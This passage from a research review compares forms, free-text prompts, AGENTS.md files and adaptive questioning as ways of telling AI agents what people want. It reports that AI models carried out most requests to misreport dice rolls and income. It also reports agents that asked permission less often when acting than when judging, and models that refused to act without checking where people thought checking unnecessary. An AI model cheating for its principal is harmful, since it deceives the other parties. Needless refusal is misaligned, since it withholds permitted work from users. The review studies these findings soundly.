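Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's reluctance to see themselves as cheats. To cheat with rules, a person has to write something like "if the roll is 2, report 6," which is an obvious lie. With examples, they only have to pick a set of reports that happens to look generous. With the dial, they can ask for profit without ever describing the lie that produces it. The researchers also asked people about their feelings afterward but found no clear pattern in the answers, so this explanation rests on the choices people made.

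The dial's figure may overstate dishonesty. The dial had seven settings, and presumably only the one at the far end counted as fully honest. Someone who set it at random would appear honest about 14% of the time, which is close to what the researchers found. The pattern held when Köbis and colleagues measured the size of the reported rolls instead, but a careless setting in the middle of the dial would raise those too. Careless choices are unlikely to explain the whole difference between the dial and the rules. People who picked an example set would appear honest one time in three if they chose at random, yet they were still honest much less often than people who used rules.

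All three formats have fixed fields, so all three are forms by the usual definition. The rules are a table with six boxes, and the dial is a single field for a tradeoff. Honesty was about 75% with the rules and about 15% with the dial. What an interface's fields make people write is therefore a much better guide to the result than whether it counts as a form.

The experiment also raises a problem for the match rate. Because the researchers assigned people at random, the groups should have been equally honest, and 95% of those who reported for themselves told the truth. A machine that follows the dial therefore acts differently from how most principals would have acted themselves. Even if embarrassment was all that kept people honest, most would probably count it as part of their preferences, since it reflects the kind of person they want to be. One could argue instead that the dial revealed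 what they wanted all along.

Just as an agent can misreport a die roll, an agent told to "save as much as possible" on a trip might claim a student discount for a traveler who is not a student. A form could reduce this risk by showing what a setting implies ("this may include discounts you don't qualify for") before the person confirms it. That would make the broad goal more like a rule, though Köbis and colleagues did not test this.

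In a later experiment with the dice, 390 people wrote instructions in their own words. About 25% said they had asked for at least some cheating, close to the rate with the table of rules. Human raters who read the same instructions judged that 40% had, perhaps because some people worded their requests vaguely enough to deny them.

In this experiment and a similar one about declaring income for tax, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. The AI models carried out about 60% of them in the tax experiment and 95% in the dice experiment. These models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are far behind current ones, and newer models may refuse more often. The most reliable way to reduce cheating was to add an explicit ban on misreporting the dice to the end of the person's instructions. A general reminder about fairness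 and integrity helped less. An explicit statement of scope had a similar effect on coding agents.

### Forms against free text

None of these experiments randomly assigned people to a fixed form or a free-text prompt and compared what an AI decided for them. Köbis and colleagues come closest, but they randomized only among the table, the examples and the dial, and they tested free text later on different people. Ellis and Huang mention two studies, by Fedyk and colleagues and by Lai and colleagues, that recorded stated preferences on rating scales, which are a kind of form. Neither study paid people according to the result or looked separately at how a model responds to the ratings and to the choices.

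The lottery experiment could easily include a form with the question, "What sure payment would you accept instead of a 50% chance of $100?" If someone answers $30, then 30^(1−γ) = 0.5 × 100^(1−γ), which gives a γ of about 0.42. An agent can apply that number to any other lottery. For example, it would choose a sure $30 over an 80% chance of $40 for this person.

One such answer might do better than the 71% that people achieved with a paragraph, since a model based mainly on γ matched 75% of people's choices. But it might also do worse, because the model estimated γ from 13 decisions, and a figure typed into a box could be far off, as people's stated weights often are. The form would also fail the people who gained most from showing their choices, those prone to Allais's reversals. An agent given only a γ of 0.42 takes the 25% chance of $30 over the 20% chance of $40. These people would want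 the $40 gamble, but the agent couldn't learn that from the field.

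## When extra requirements help an AI model and when they hurt

A stated requirement helps if the AI model would otherwise have guessed wrong. But each requirement takes time to write, and a long list makes the model more likely to miss one. Experiments suggest that novices leave out most of what they want, and that many of the instructions people do write add no new information.

### Training people to state requirements

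In *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?*, Ma, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial with 30 people who had little experience writing complex prompts. Each person saw two finished programs and wrote prompts to reproduce them. One was a game they could play, either tic-tac-toe or Connect Four. The other was a chatbot that gave travel advice or helped with outlines, and they could read some of its conversations. The programs had unusual features, such as crossing out the winning cells.

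The score was the average of the percentage of the program's requirements that the prompt stated correctly and the percentage of the program's features that appeared when OpenAI's GPT-4o followed the prompt. Everyone took one test before 40 minutes of training and another afterward, with different programs.

Half the participants practiced writing requirements by describing a Tetris game and an email proofreader to a tutoring chatbot, which pointed out what they had missed or got wrong. If someone wrote only "use keys to move pieces," the system could show them a Tetris game in which pieces moved upward. The other half watched a 20-minute video about prompting and practiced on the same two programs with ChatGPT.

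The requirement group's average score rose 19 points, from 21.9% to 40.9%, while the comparison group's rose 0.7 points from 24.8%. (The paper's abstract rounds these gains to 20% and 1%.) When a newer model, o3-mini, followed the same prompts, the gains were 23 and 2 points.

People improved more at stating requirements (25.4 points) than at getting the program they wanted (12.7 points). A model may include a feature that nobody requested or omit one that someone did. Text-only versions of Connect Four always displayed a message showing whose turn it was, even when the prompt didn't ask for it. Six people who did ask for it got graphical versions of the game, and only one of those displayed the message.

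Ma and colleagues also ran everyone's prompts through Prompt Maker, a popular tool that rewrites prompts. This raised the comparison group's gain to 7.3 points, still well below 19.1. The tool sometimes added common features, such as a message for a tied game, but it never added the requirement to cross out the winning cells to any of the 51 prompts that lacked it. It also turned lettered lists into numbered ones for four of the five people who had asked for letters. Prompt Maker is simple, and a better tool would probably make fewer mistakes, but no rewriting tool can add a requirement that only the principal knows about.

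The trial is small, and only the requirement group had a tutor, so some of the gain may come simply from getting feedback. The participants also copied requirements from a program in front of them, which is easier than working out their own. Even so, the trained group scored only about 41%. The Tetris exercise suggests that forms could be improved by showing people what a vague answer would allow. For example, a traveler who types "short layover" could see the longest layover the agent would accept.

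### What models get right without being told

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured what happens when a prompt leaves a requirement out. They collected 20 requirements each for explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. The requirements came from published prompts, a model's suggestions of what could go wrong, and errors in models' answers. The researchers kept a requirement only if at least one of three human reviewers considered it important. Each prompt stated ten of its task's 20 requirements, rotated so that each appeared equally often, and the researchers checked the answers against all 20.

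Leaving a requirement unstated lowered the model's accuracy on it by 22.6 percentage points on average, and by up to 93.1. But in 41.1% of cases, the model still met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time, and this share varied a lot by type of requirement.

| Type of requirement | Share reliably met when unstated |
|---|---|
| All requirements | 41.1% |
| Format, such as starting with a summary | 70.7% |
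| Taken from developers' existing prompts | 65.2% |
| Conditional, such as warning about the weather when relevant | 22.9% |

Developers were therefore often specifying things the model would have done anyway. Models were worst at guessing conditional requirements, which apply only in certain situations. This is a problem for forms, because most fields take one answer that applies everywhere. A traveler whose answer depends on the situation needs a place to explain the conditions.

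The figures probably overstate how well a model can guess an individual's wishes, because the researchers chose requirements that many developers might share. A model is more likely to meet those by default than private or unusual ones.

A model's defaults can also change without warning. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o between May and August 2024, the model was 48% less likely to produce easily skimmed text when the prompt didn't ask for it. Across the updates that Yang and colleagues studied, accuracy fell by more than 20 points on 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the share for stated ones. Such changes matter little for a single flight purchase, but a standing instruction to book all of someone's work trips may stay in use through several changes of model.

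### The cost of a longer list

But models followed requirements less reliably when the prompt stated all of them. When a prompt contained one requirement, models met it 98.7% of the time on average. With 19, GPT-4o met the stated requirements 85.0% of the time, and Llama 3.3, a smaller open model from Meta, met them 79.7% of the time. Some requirements conflicted with each other, but models also met others less often without any obvious conflict. GPT-4o's accuracy on an instruction to use analogies and examples fell by 81.3 percentage points.

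These figures allow a rough estimate of when a requirement is worth adding. If GPT-4o's accuracy falls steadily from 98.7% to 85.0% over 18 additions, each addition lowers accuracy on every other requirement by about 0.76 points. The nineteenth requirement therefore lowers accuracy on the other 18 by a combined total of about 14 points. The model meets the new requirement 85% of the time once it is in the prompt, so adding it increases the average number of requirements met only if the model would otherwise have met it less than about 71% of the time (85 − 14). For the fifth requirement in a list of five, the threshold is about 93%, so a short list can include almost anything the model doesn't already do reliably.

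The estimate gives all requirements equal weight, but they are rarely equally important. A reminder about visas can be worth including even if the model usually mentions them without it, because the traveler may be turned away at the border if the model omits them.

Yang and colleagues also tested a program that searched for the best subset of requirements to include in a prompt. Starting with prompts that contained 19 requirements, it shortened them by 41% to 45% and raised Llama 3.3's average accuracy by 3.8 points, even with the removed requirements included in the score. It removed formatting requirements most often. Another program, which mainly reworded and reorganized the prompts, raised accuracy by 5.8 points, so the way a prompt presents its requirements matters as well as the number.

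### How newer models handle long lists

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 are far behind current models. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on drafting documents to set requirements. In some tasks, each requirement applied to one section, such as "write this section in German," while in others, every requirement applied to the whole document. The table shows the average score, where 1 means the model met every requirement.

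| Model | Requirements tied to sections | Requirements for the whole document |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano (a small model) | 0.59 | 0.71 |

All the large models did better when each requirement had its own section than when requirements applied to the whole document, even though the tasks with separate sections contained roughly ten times as many requirements. Part of this gap may arise because a rule for a whole document can be broken in more places. Adding requirements elsewhere in the document hardly affected how well the large models handled a given section. Only the small model struggled with the number of requirements. Another model graded many of the answers, and its judgments matched human ones imperfectly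 (an F1 score of 0.73, where 1 is perfect).

A form could copy this arrangement with separate sections for the outbound flight, the return flight and the hotel. "No early departures" is less ambiguous under "return flight" than at the end of a paragraph about the whole trip.

A model can also meet most requirements on average but rarely meet all of them. If GPT-4o met each of 19 requirements 85% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all of them only about 5% of the time (0.85¹⁹ ≈ 0.05). In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) measured how often 15 models met every requirement when given up to 12 at a time. The best model, GPT-5.5, met all of them less than half the time once there were seven. For 12 of the models, the limit was three or fewer. Planning the answer didn't help, while correcting a draft or making five attempts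 let models handle only one or two more requirements.

Many of these requirements were word puzzles, such as never using the letter "e" or keeping every word to at most eight characters. Models had the most trouble with rules they had to track throughout the answer, and much less with yes-or-no decisions. Checking whether a ticket is refundable is closer to a yes-or-no decision, so an agent choosing a flight should do better than these results suggest. If the principal enters a price limit or an arrival time in a number or date field, ordinary software can check flights against it, which leaves the model with fewer requirements to track. Software can't do this with free text until something has turned the text into data.

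Users may not notice when a model drops a requirement. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) found that models followed a single instruction about 96% of the time. When given 20 instructions, a Claude Sonnet model followed 60% of them, a Gemini model 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%. The models gave no error message when they ignored an instruction, so a user who has filled in 20 fields may reasonably assume that the model used them all.

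### Guidelines for one kind of task

A developer can also work out which details a particular kind of task needs and ask users for those. Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis (2026), in *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization*, described a way to do this automatically:

1. One model plays the user. It gets a vague request, a draft guideline and the correct answer, and writes a fuller prompt.
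2. Another model sees only that prompt and tries to complete the task.
3. An optimization program revises the guideline based on which attempts failed, and the process repeats.

The guideline for short coding tasks became something like a form, with headings for function names, inputs, return values, error handling and examples. It covers details that people easily forget, such as whether the order of a list matters.

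Leaving out such details lowered performance on math, medical and coding questions by up to 95.3%. Prompts written with the guidelines improved performance by 15.5% to 81.7% on average. Existing prompt-rewriting tools recovered little of the loss, as in the trial by Ma and colleagues.

But the simulated user had the correct answer in front of it. Richter and colleagues rejected prompts that copied too much of the answer, but they acknowledge that their measure can miss rephrased content. A real user may also not know what the guideline asks for. Someone seeking medical advice can leave out an allergy because they forgot it, which a good question would fix, or because they don't know they have it. The results are best read as showing how much the right questions help when the user can answer all of them.

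### Standing instructions for coding agents

Software developers often keep instructions for AI agents in a file called AGENTS.md, which the agent reads whenever it works on the project. A typical file describes how the code is organized, how to run the tests and which conventions to follow. More than 60,000 public projects have one.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these files help agents fix bugs and add features. Its benchmark has 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written such files. Four agents attempted each task with no file, with a model-written file, and with the developers' file. An attempt succeeded if the new code passed all the tests.

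| Agent's model | No file | Model-written file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

Neither kind of file made a statistically significant difference to success compared with no file. The developers' files raised success by 2.4 points on average (p = 0.21), but the gain would be only about half a point without Qwen3, the weakest model. Model-written files lowered success by about 2 points on this benchmark and by 0.5 on 300 SWE-bench tasks. They raised the cost of running the agents by 20% to 23%, and the developers' files raised it by about 19%.

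The paper's conclusion has become milder since its first version. In an earlier abstract, Gloaguen and colleagues reported that such files "generally reduce task success rates." According to The Decoder, a technology news site, that version found worse results in five of eight tests of model-written files but a gain of about 4 points from the developers' files, so the case for harm rested on the model-written files. In the revised version, those files still do worse in five of eight tests, but the drops are not statistically significant and could easily be due to chance. Gloaguen and colleagues now claim that the files don't generally improve success, and the gain from the developers' files has shrunk to 2.4 points.

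All the agents in the new benchmark, including those with no AGENTS.md file, received a structured description of the task. Many of the original requests were too vague to test, so a model had rewritten them under six headings: description, steps to reproduce, expected behavior, observed behavior, specification and additional information. The study therefore measures how much standing instructions add to a description that already resembles a completed form, but not whether the form itself helps.

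A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to answering that question. Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite the SWE-bench descriptions in this format. Without an AGENTS.md file, GPT-5.2's success rate then rose from 57.0% to 70.8%, and Qwen3's from 30.3% to 46.9%. These gains are large, but the rewriting model could see the correct fix. It was told not to reveal the solution, but it could still add precise details that the person reporting the bug might not have known. The experiment can't separate the benefit of those details from the benefit of the headings.

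The agents mostly followed the files. For example, they used the package tool uv 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it, and fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. A developer who wants everyone to use uv would consider this a success, but the benchmark doesn't measure it, because it only tests the finished code. The study may therefore underestimate how much the files help agents work the way developers want.

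The files may also repeat what agents can read elsewhere. When the researchers deleted the projects' other documentation, model-written files raised success by an average of 2.7 points across the three agents tested. Instructions seem more useful when they contain something the agent can't find on its own.

### Faster runs and missing facts

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, found that a coding agent worked faster with these files. They had OpenAI's Codex agent recreate 124 small code changes from ten projects, with and without the project's AGENTS.md file. With the file, the median run took 28.6% less time and the agent's output was 16.6% shorter. Median total token use, which includes everything the agent read, barely changed.

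Lulla and colleagues did not fully check whether the code was correct. They looked at 50 of the results to confirm that the agent had made a real attempt, but an agent that makes a real attempt can still finish sooner by testing less. Gloaguen and colleagues found that the files led to more testing and higher costs, even for a closely related model running in Codex. The tasks may explain part of the difference between the findings, since Lulla and colleagues used only changes of up to 100 lines, from projects whose files covered certain topics.

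*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) did check correctness, using two newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 53.3% of attempts without a context file and 55.6% with one, while GPT-5.5's success rate was 58.8% without it and 56.9% with it. With at most 17 tasks per agent, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Khatri examined the near misses and concluded that the agents had lacked skill, not information about the project. But missing requirements could also explain some of these failures. In one, the agent retried a request after its login had expired, whereas the correct solution renewed the login in advance. One more sentence in the task description might have prevented this mistake, but that sentence would be out of place in a general file about the project.

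One line in a file, a warning that the project's full test suite took more than 20 minutes, did seem to help. With the warning, Claude ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and its average time fell from about 45 minutes to 34. The finding comes from five tasks, and Khatri treats it as exploratory. But the warning is a good example of a useful instruction, because it told the agent something it could otherwise learn only by running the tests.

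Including every kind of information in an instruction file doesn't guarantee a better result, even when the agent has nothing else to work from. In *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation*, Polandra, Higo and Kula (2026) had agents rebuild five small code libraries from instruction files alone, testing every combination of five kinds of content. GPT-5.4 had its highest rate of fully correct libraries with step-by-step instructions for rebuilding the library. Gemma 4, a smaller model that never produced a fully correct library, did best with descriptions of the functions. A developer who tunes a form for one model may therefore need to test it again on another.

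### Which fields earn their place

The most useful fields collect facts about the principal that the agent can't look up or guess. A travel form might sort its questions like this:

| What the agent needs to know | Can it find out or guess? | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| How to lay out the list of flights | Usually guesses well | Nothing |
| Whether long layovers are bad | Usually guesses well | Only whether this traveler has an unusual limit |
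| Whether the destination requires a visa | Can look up the rules, but not the traveler's passport | Nationality |
| Whether the traveler needs a wheelchair | No | Ask directly |
| Whether the meeting might move | No | Ask directly, and what to do if it does |

The visa row shows how a form can ask people for facts instead of instructions. If the principal enters their nationality, the agent can work out the visa requirement for any country on the route. Someone who writes "remind me about the visa" must already know they might need one.

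A developer can test a field by running the agent with and without people's answers to it. If the agent nearly always buys the same flight either way, the field is probably wasting people's time. But some fields, such as the one about wheelchairs, rarely change the purchase and yet matter enormously to the few people who need them. These should stay on the form as optional questions, and the agent doesn't need to receive them when they are blank. A long checklist can then help people remember their objectives without giving the agent a long list of instructions.

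## Fixed forms compared with questions asked along the way

A form puts the same questions to everyone, before the principal or the delegate has seen any options. An adaptive method picks each question based on earlier answers, or shows the principal some options and lets them revise their request. Adaptive methods can skip questions that make no difference to the decision and raise points a form's designer did not anticipate. But they work only if the agent can tell which questions matter, and in recent tests agents were often bad at this.

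### What a question is worth

A question is worth asking if its answer could improve the decision by enough to justify the trouble of answering. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn this idea, which decision theorists developed decades ago, into a rule for AI agents:

value of a question = Σ p(y) V(y) − V₀

Here y is a possible answer and p(y) is how likely the agent thinks it is. V(y) is the expected value of the agent's best choice after getting that answer, and V₀ is the expected value of its best choice now. The agent asks the most valuable question if its value exceeds the burden of asking. Otherwise it goes ahead without asking.

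Suppose an agent has found flights A and B from the earlier example. B costs $300 more and saves 16 hours. The agent estimates a 60% chance that the traveler values an hour at $40 and a 40% chance that they value it at $10. B is then worth either $340 more than A (16 × $40 − $300) or $140 less (16 × $10 − $300).

If the agent doesn't ask, it should buy B, which is worth $148 more than A on average (0.6 × 340 − 0.4 × 140). If it asks how much the traveler values an hour, it can buy B when the answer is $40 and A when it is $10. That raises the average gain over A to $204 (0.6 × 340). Asking is therefore worth $56, far more than a minute of most travelers' time.

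The agent could also ask whether Thursday's meeting starts at 9 a.m. or noon. If both flights land on Wednesday, the answer won't change which ticket it buys. On a route where the cheaper flight lands at 10 a.m. on Thursday, the answer could decide the choice. The designer of a fixed form can't know which situation a traveler will face, so they have to ask every traveler or leave the question out.

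Dong and colleagues compared their rule with several simpler strategies in simulated guessing games, shopping and flight choices. Agents that always asked a set number of questions did better as that number rose, then worse once the burden of extra questions outweighed their benefit. The best number varied by task. The rule matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 tests.

The agent following the rule did badly when the penalty for asking questions was highest. In one guessing game, it scored −0.96 at that penalty, while an agent that never asked anything scored 0. An agent with accurate probabilities shouldn't lose on average by following the rule, so the model had probably overestimated how much the answers would help. The tests also provide little direct evidence about forms, because the simpler agents had a fixed number of questions, not a fixed list.

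### Questions from a model against written prompts

Much of the recent work on adaptive questions builds on an experiment by Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. They recruited 388 people and studied three topics: which online articles someone would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Some participants wrote a short paragraph about their preferences. Others spent five minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4, which either asked them open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or made up examples for them to judge. GPT-4 then predicted each person's answers to new cases.

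In six of ten comparisons, the AI made better predictions after asking questions than after reading a written prompt. Yes-or-no questions beat written prompts on all three subjects, although the result for stealing bread could be due to chance. People generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing a prompt, and often less.

Predictions about email addresses were slightly worse with the written prompts than with no information. This may be noise, but some people had written rules they didn't actually follow. One wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". Showing that person an example address ending in ".edu" would have exposed the mistake, just as a sample flight can expose a badly chosen price limit.

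Yes-or-no questions restrict answers as much as checkboxes do. Their success suggests that people benefited more from good questions than from the freedom to answer at length. But nobody in the experiment answered a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from adapting the questions and how much from asking any at all.

### Whether agents ask about the right things

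*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, November 2026) presents a benchmark of 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and scheduling nurses. The agent receives a short request and incomplete records. A person playing the client knows several facts that are missing from both, and the agent can ask about them before it submits a plan. If the client rejects the plan, the agent can revise it up to twice.

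Optimization software can identify which missing facts change the best plan. Tang and colleagues also included decoys, similar facts that don't change it. In one task with two vehicles, requiring vehicle 1 to be back by 10:00 changes the best plan, but requiring vehicle 2 to be back by 10:40 does not.

Nineteen people played the client in 79 sessions covering 22 of the tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent. When the agent had to ask for the missing facts, 32.9% of its first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 6.3% when the opening message included all the facts. Revisions reduced these figures to 7.6% and 3.8%.

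People gave short answers and mentioned about 1.4 of their facts per reply. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies rejected it or hinted at the problem without stating the fact that would fix it, compared with 7% for a standard AI-simulated client. Experiments with simulated users can therefore make recovering from a bad first plan look easier than it is.

The researchers next built a simulated client that replied more like the participants and used it to test four models on all 43 tasks.

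| Model | Questions per task | First plans that were impossible | Relevant facts asked about | Decoys asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 39% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 36% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 36% | 29% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 2% | 0% |

When the same models had every fact at the start, they produced impossible plans only 5% to 28% of the time, so they could usually solve a fully specified problem. Asking more questions didn't guarantee better ones. On a set of 17 larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task, but the client gave it 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the decoys.

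Choosing which questions to ask is hard partly because the value of one fact can depend on the others. In the vehicle task, a 25-minute limit on each ride makes no difference by itself, but it changes the best plan once the agent knows everything else. An agent that judges the value of each question separately, as Dong and colleagues' rule does, could skip the question about ride times.

The benchmark probably makes asking harder than it would be in an office, because clients answer only questions about specific things, such as a particular vehicle. The agent gets nothing by asking "any other constraints?", while a real dispatcher might reply with many of the missing facts. The hidden facts also come in recognizable kinds, including breakdowns, new orders, unwritten rules and outdated records. A short daily form with a field for each kind might collect many of them before planning starts,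 though Tang and colleagues didn't test one.

### Showing plans the request ruled out

A principal can answer every question on a form and still misstate what they would accept. A traveler might request restaurants rated at least 3.8 but accept one rated 3.3 if meals average under $30. A minimum-rating field excludes those restaurants, and the traveler may not realize they would make this tradeoff until they see the prices.

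*How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses 88 travel tasks built around hidden tradeoffs like this one. A simulated user accepted any plan that met one strict condition and was about as good as the best plan the original request allowed. An AI planner that followed the original request found an acceptable plan in 12% of the tasks. Adding the missing tradeoff raised this to 55%, while discarding all the user's preferences lowered it to 8%. The standard is demanding, since most plans that satisfied the original request failed it.

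The researchers then tried four ways of revising the request before planning began. Each used the same model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, and could use up to ten answers or reactions from the user. In the middle column, plans the user would clearly accept count more than borderline ones.

| How the agent revised the request | Acceptable plans the request then allowed | Tasks where the planner found one |
|---|---|---|
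| No revision | 0.8% | 12% |
| Asked about preferences | 9.6% | 22% |
| Checked possible plans without consulting the user | 22.9% | 19% |
| Showed plans outside the request, one at a time | 43.6% | 35% |
| Showed pairs of plans to test a guessed tradeoff | 28.6% | 26% |
| Researchers added the correct tradeoff | 53.8% | 55% |

Showing users single plans worked better than asking them questions, and most of the benefit came from their first few reactions. After that, the revised requests allowed more good plans but also many bad ones, and the planner's results stopped improving. Agents that chose their own approach spent only about a tenth of their actions showing plans to the user. Still, when Gemini 3.6 Flash worked this way, its final plans were acceptable in 31% to 36% of tasks, about as often as with the best of the four set methods.

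The simulated user also answered questions without giving numbers or limits. This reflects the theory that people can't state their tradeoffs in advance, but this design makes asking questions less useful. A question such as "how much cheaper would a restaurant rated 3.3 have to be?" might have worked better with a real person who could give a rough figure.

To check that the tradeoffs were realistic, the researchers had 20 people read descriptions of travelers and choose between a plan that fit the traveler's request and one that didn't. A majority chose the plan that didn't fit every time it offered the intended tradeoff. When it instead offered something the traveler didn't care about, most people kept to the request. The majority agreed with the simulated user in 11 of 12 scenarios and split evenly in the other. This supports the simulated user's judgments, but it doesn't show that real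 travelers overlook these tradeoffs in their own requests, because the participants were choosing for someone whose preferences they had just read.

### Free conversation against fixed questions

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) compared a conversation with a fixed set of questions, but people asked the planning software the questions rather than answering them. The 131 participants had 15 minutes to plan a family's afternoon from 19 activities that couldn't all fit. Each activity was worth points, and participants earned a bonus based on how close their total came to the maximum of 27.

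One group chose from templates such as "why is this activity not in the plan?" or "how can I fit it in?" The other could ask anything in their own words or pick from questions a model suggested. Both groups got answers from the same underlying program.

| | Fixed templates | Free conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 65 | 66 |
| Average score | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| Reached the maximum | 9 | 10 |
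| Average number of questions | 22.8 | 11.4 |
| Time spent | 14.0 minutes | 13.9 minutes |

The difference in scores could easily be due to chance, but people rated the conversational version significantly more helpful. This is another sign that users' opinions of an interface are a poor guide to the quality of the decisions they make with it. Within the conversation group, people who asked more questions scored higher (a correlation of 0.33), but there was no such link in the template group. More motivated people may have both asked more questions and scored higher.

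Participants also knew exactly how much each activity was worth, so the experiment tests whether conversation helps people pursue objectives they already know, not whether it helps them discover new ones.

Aporia is a programming tool that asks yes-or-no questions to help programmers discover how they want new software to behave. It shows five questions at a time, with arguments for each answer, and records the programmer's decisions in an editable list. In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026) tested it with 14 programmers adding features to a website for managing conference papers. One question was whether authors should be able to see who reviewed their work. Each programmer also did a similar task with Claude Code, which used the same model but asked questions only occasionally.

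Programmers made about three times as many decisions in total with Aporia as with Claude Code, and 13.5 times as many in response to questions. They also had a better idea of what they had built. When they described the rules their software followed, the code contradicted 4.7% of their statements with Aporia and 12.1% with Claude Code. They reported no significant difference in mental effort. Nine of them said the questions raised things they hadn't considered.

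The study measured how well programmers understood their software, but not whether users of the website would have been better off. Making more decisions isn't an improvement if the agent would have made the same ones. The result is still relevant to delegation because someone who misunderstands what the agent built is unlikely to notice that it needs correcting.

Aporia combines features of a form and a conversation. Its questions depend on the project, but the answers go into a structured list. The programmers liked that list more than any other part of the tool, but three of them struggled to revise their overall goal partway through the task.

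### Inferring objectives without asking

An agent can avoid some questions by looking at what the principal is doing. The system in *Just-In-Time Objectives* takes a snapshot of the user's screen and has a model suggest a goal, such as clarifying the argument of a draft. The user can edit or replace the suggestion before the system acts on it. In a test with 205 people, the inferred objectives averaged 1.92 for accuracy on a scale from −3 to 3. In hour-long sessions, 17 people working on their own writing rated the system's output higher than a standard chatbot's.

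The system takes one to three minutes to infer an objective and apply it. It can also infer the wrong objective, since one snapshot shows little of a long or complicated task. Collecting more data would help, but it would intrude further on privacy.

The system also scores each objective's importance from 1 to 10, and these scores have the same weakness as importance weights on a form. Inferred objectives may therefore be better for filling in facts and goals than for settling tradeoffs.

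### When an agent should ask for permission

An agent may know everything about a purchase and still need to check whether it is allowed to go ahead. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) covers this case in its version of the rule for valuing questions, where an answer can be valuable because it changes what the agent is authorized to do.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests whether models recognize these situations. Its 156 short scenarios involve tasks such as deleting files, sending messages and buying things. In each, the model can act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse. The benchmark includes 48 pairs of scenarios that differ in one respect, such as whether the agent moves a file to the trash or deletes it permanently.

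Ten models judged whether to take each proposed action. Their willingness to act fell by 78 to 100 percentage points when the user hadn't asked for the action, by 17 to 63 points when the action was irreversible, and by 0 to 65 points when the stakes were higher. Whether other people would see the result made little difference. Many of the pairs of cases used to test stakes and reversibility also differed in other ways, so those figures are rough.

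All ten models asked the user less often when they carried out the tasks themselves than when they only judged what to do. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgments but in only 4.2% of runs where it had tools and could act. The cause is unclear because the two settings differed in several ways, including whether the model saw a proposed action. Still, a model's answer about whether it would check first is a poor guide to whether it will.

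Written rules worked much better. When a policy stated what the agent could do without asking, the three models Pochampally tested made the right choice at least 97% of the time. This is good evidence for putting permissions on a form. An instruction like "You may spend up to $1,200, but check with me before buying a ticket I can't change" leaves the agent less to judge than "book me a sensible flight."

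It is less clear when agents should ask if there is no such rule. Three computer science students supplied the benchmark's human answers and agreed only moderately with each other. In most scenarios where the user hadn't requested the action, the majority thought the agent could go ahead anyway. The models nearly always refused to act without checking, which some users would find irritating.

When an agent asks questions, it should ask for permission separately from anything else. The reply "Yes, go ahead with that action" led the agent to act 97.5% of the time when its question needed only a yes, but 65% of the time when the question also offered an alternative. For example, if a traveler answers "yes" to "Shall I book this, or would you prefer the later one?", the agent may not book either ticket.

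### The cost of asking

Questions take time to read and answer, and researchers account for this burden in different ways. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) adds an extra penalty for questions that are hard to read and another for those unlikely to produce a useful answer. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) bases the penalty on length, with none for messages of up to 100 words from the agent and 50 from the user. These are all simplifications, and an agent that uses the wrong penalty will ask too much or too little, even if it estimates the benefit of asking accurately.

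*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites experiments showing that the timing of an interruption also affects how well people work, and that they need time to recover from a badly timed one. People usually choose when to fill in a form, but an agent's question may arrive in the middle of a meeting. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers a person who supervises several tasks at once. If an agent looks up a missing fact itself, the person has more attention for the other tasks. An agent that does need to ask can continue with other work while it waits.

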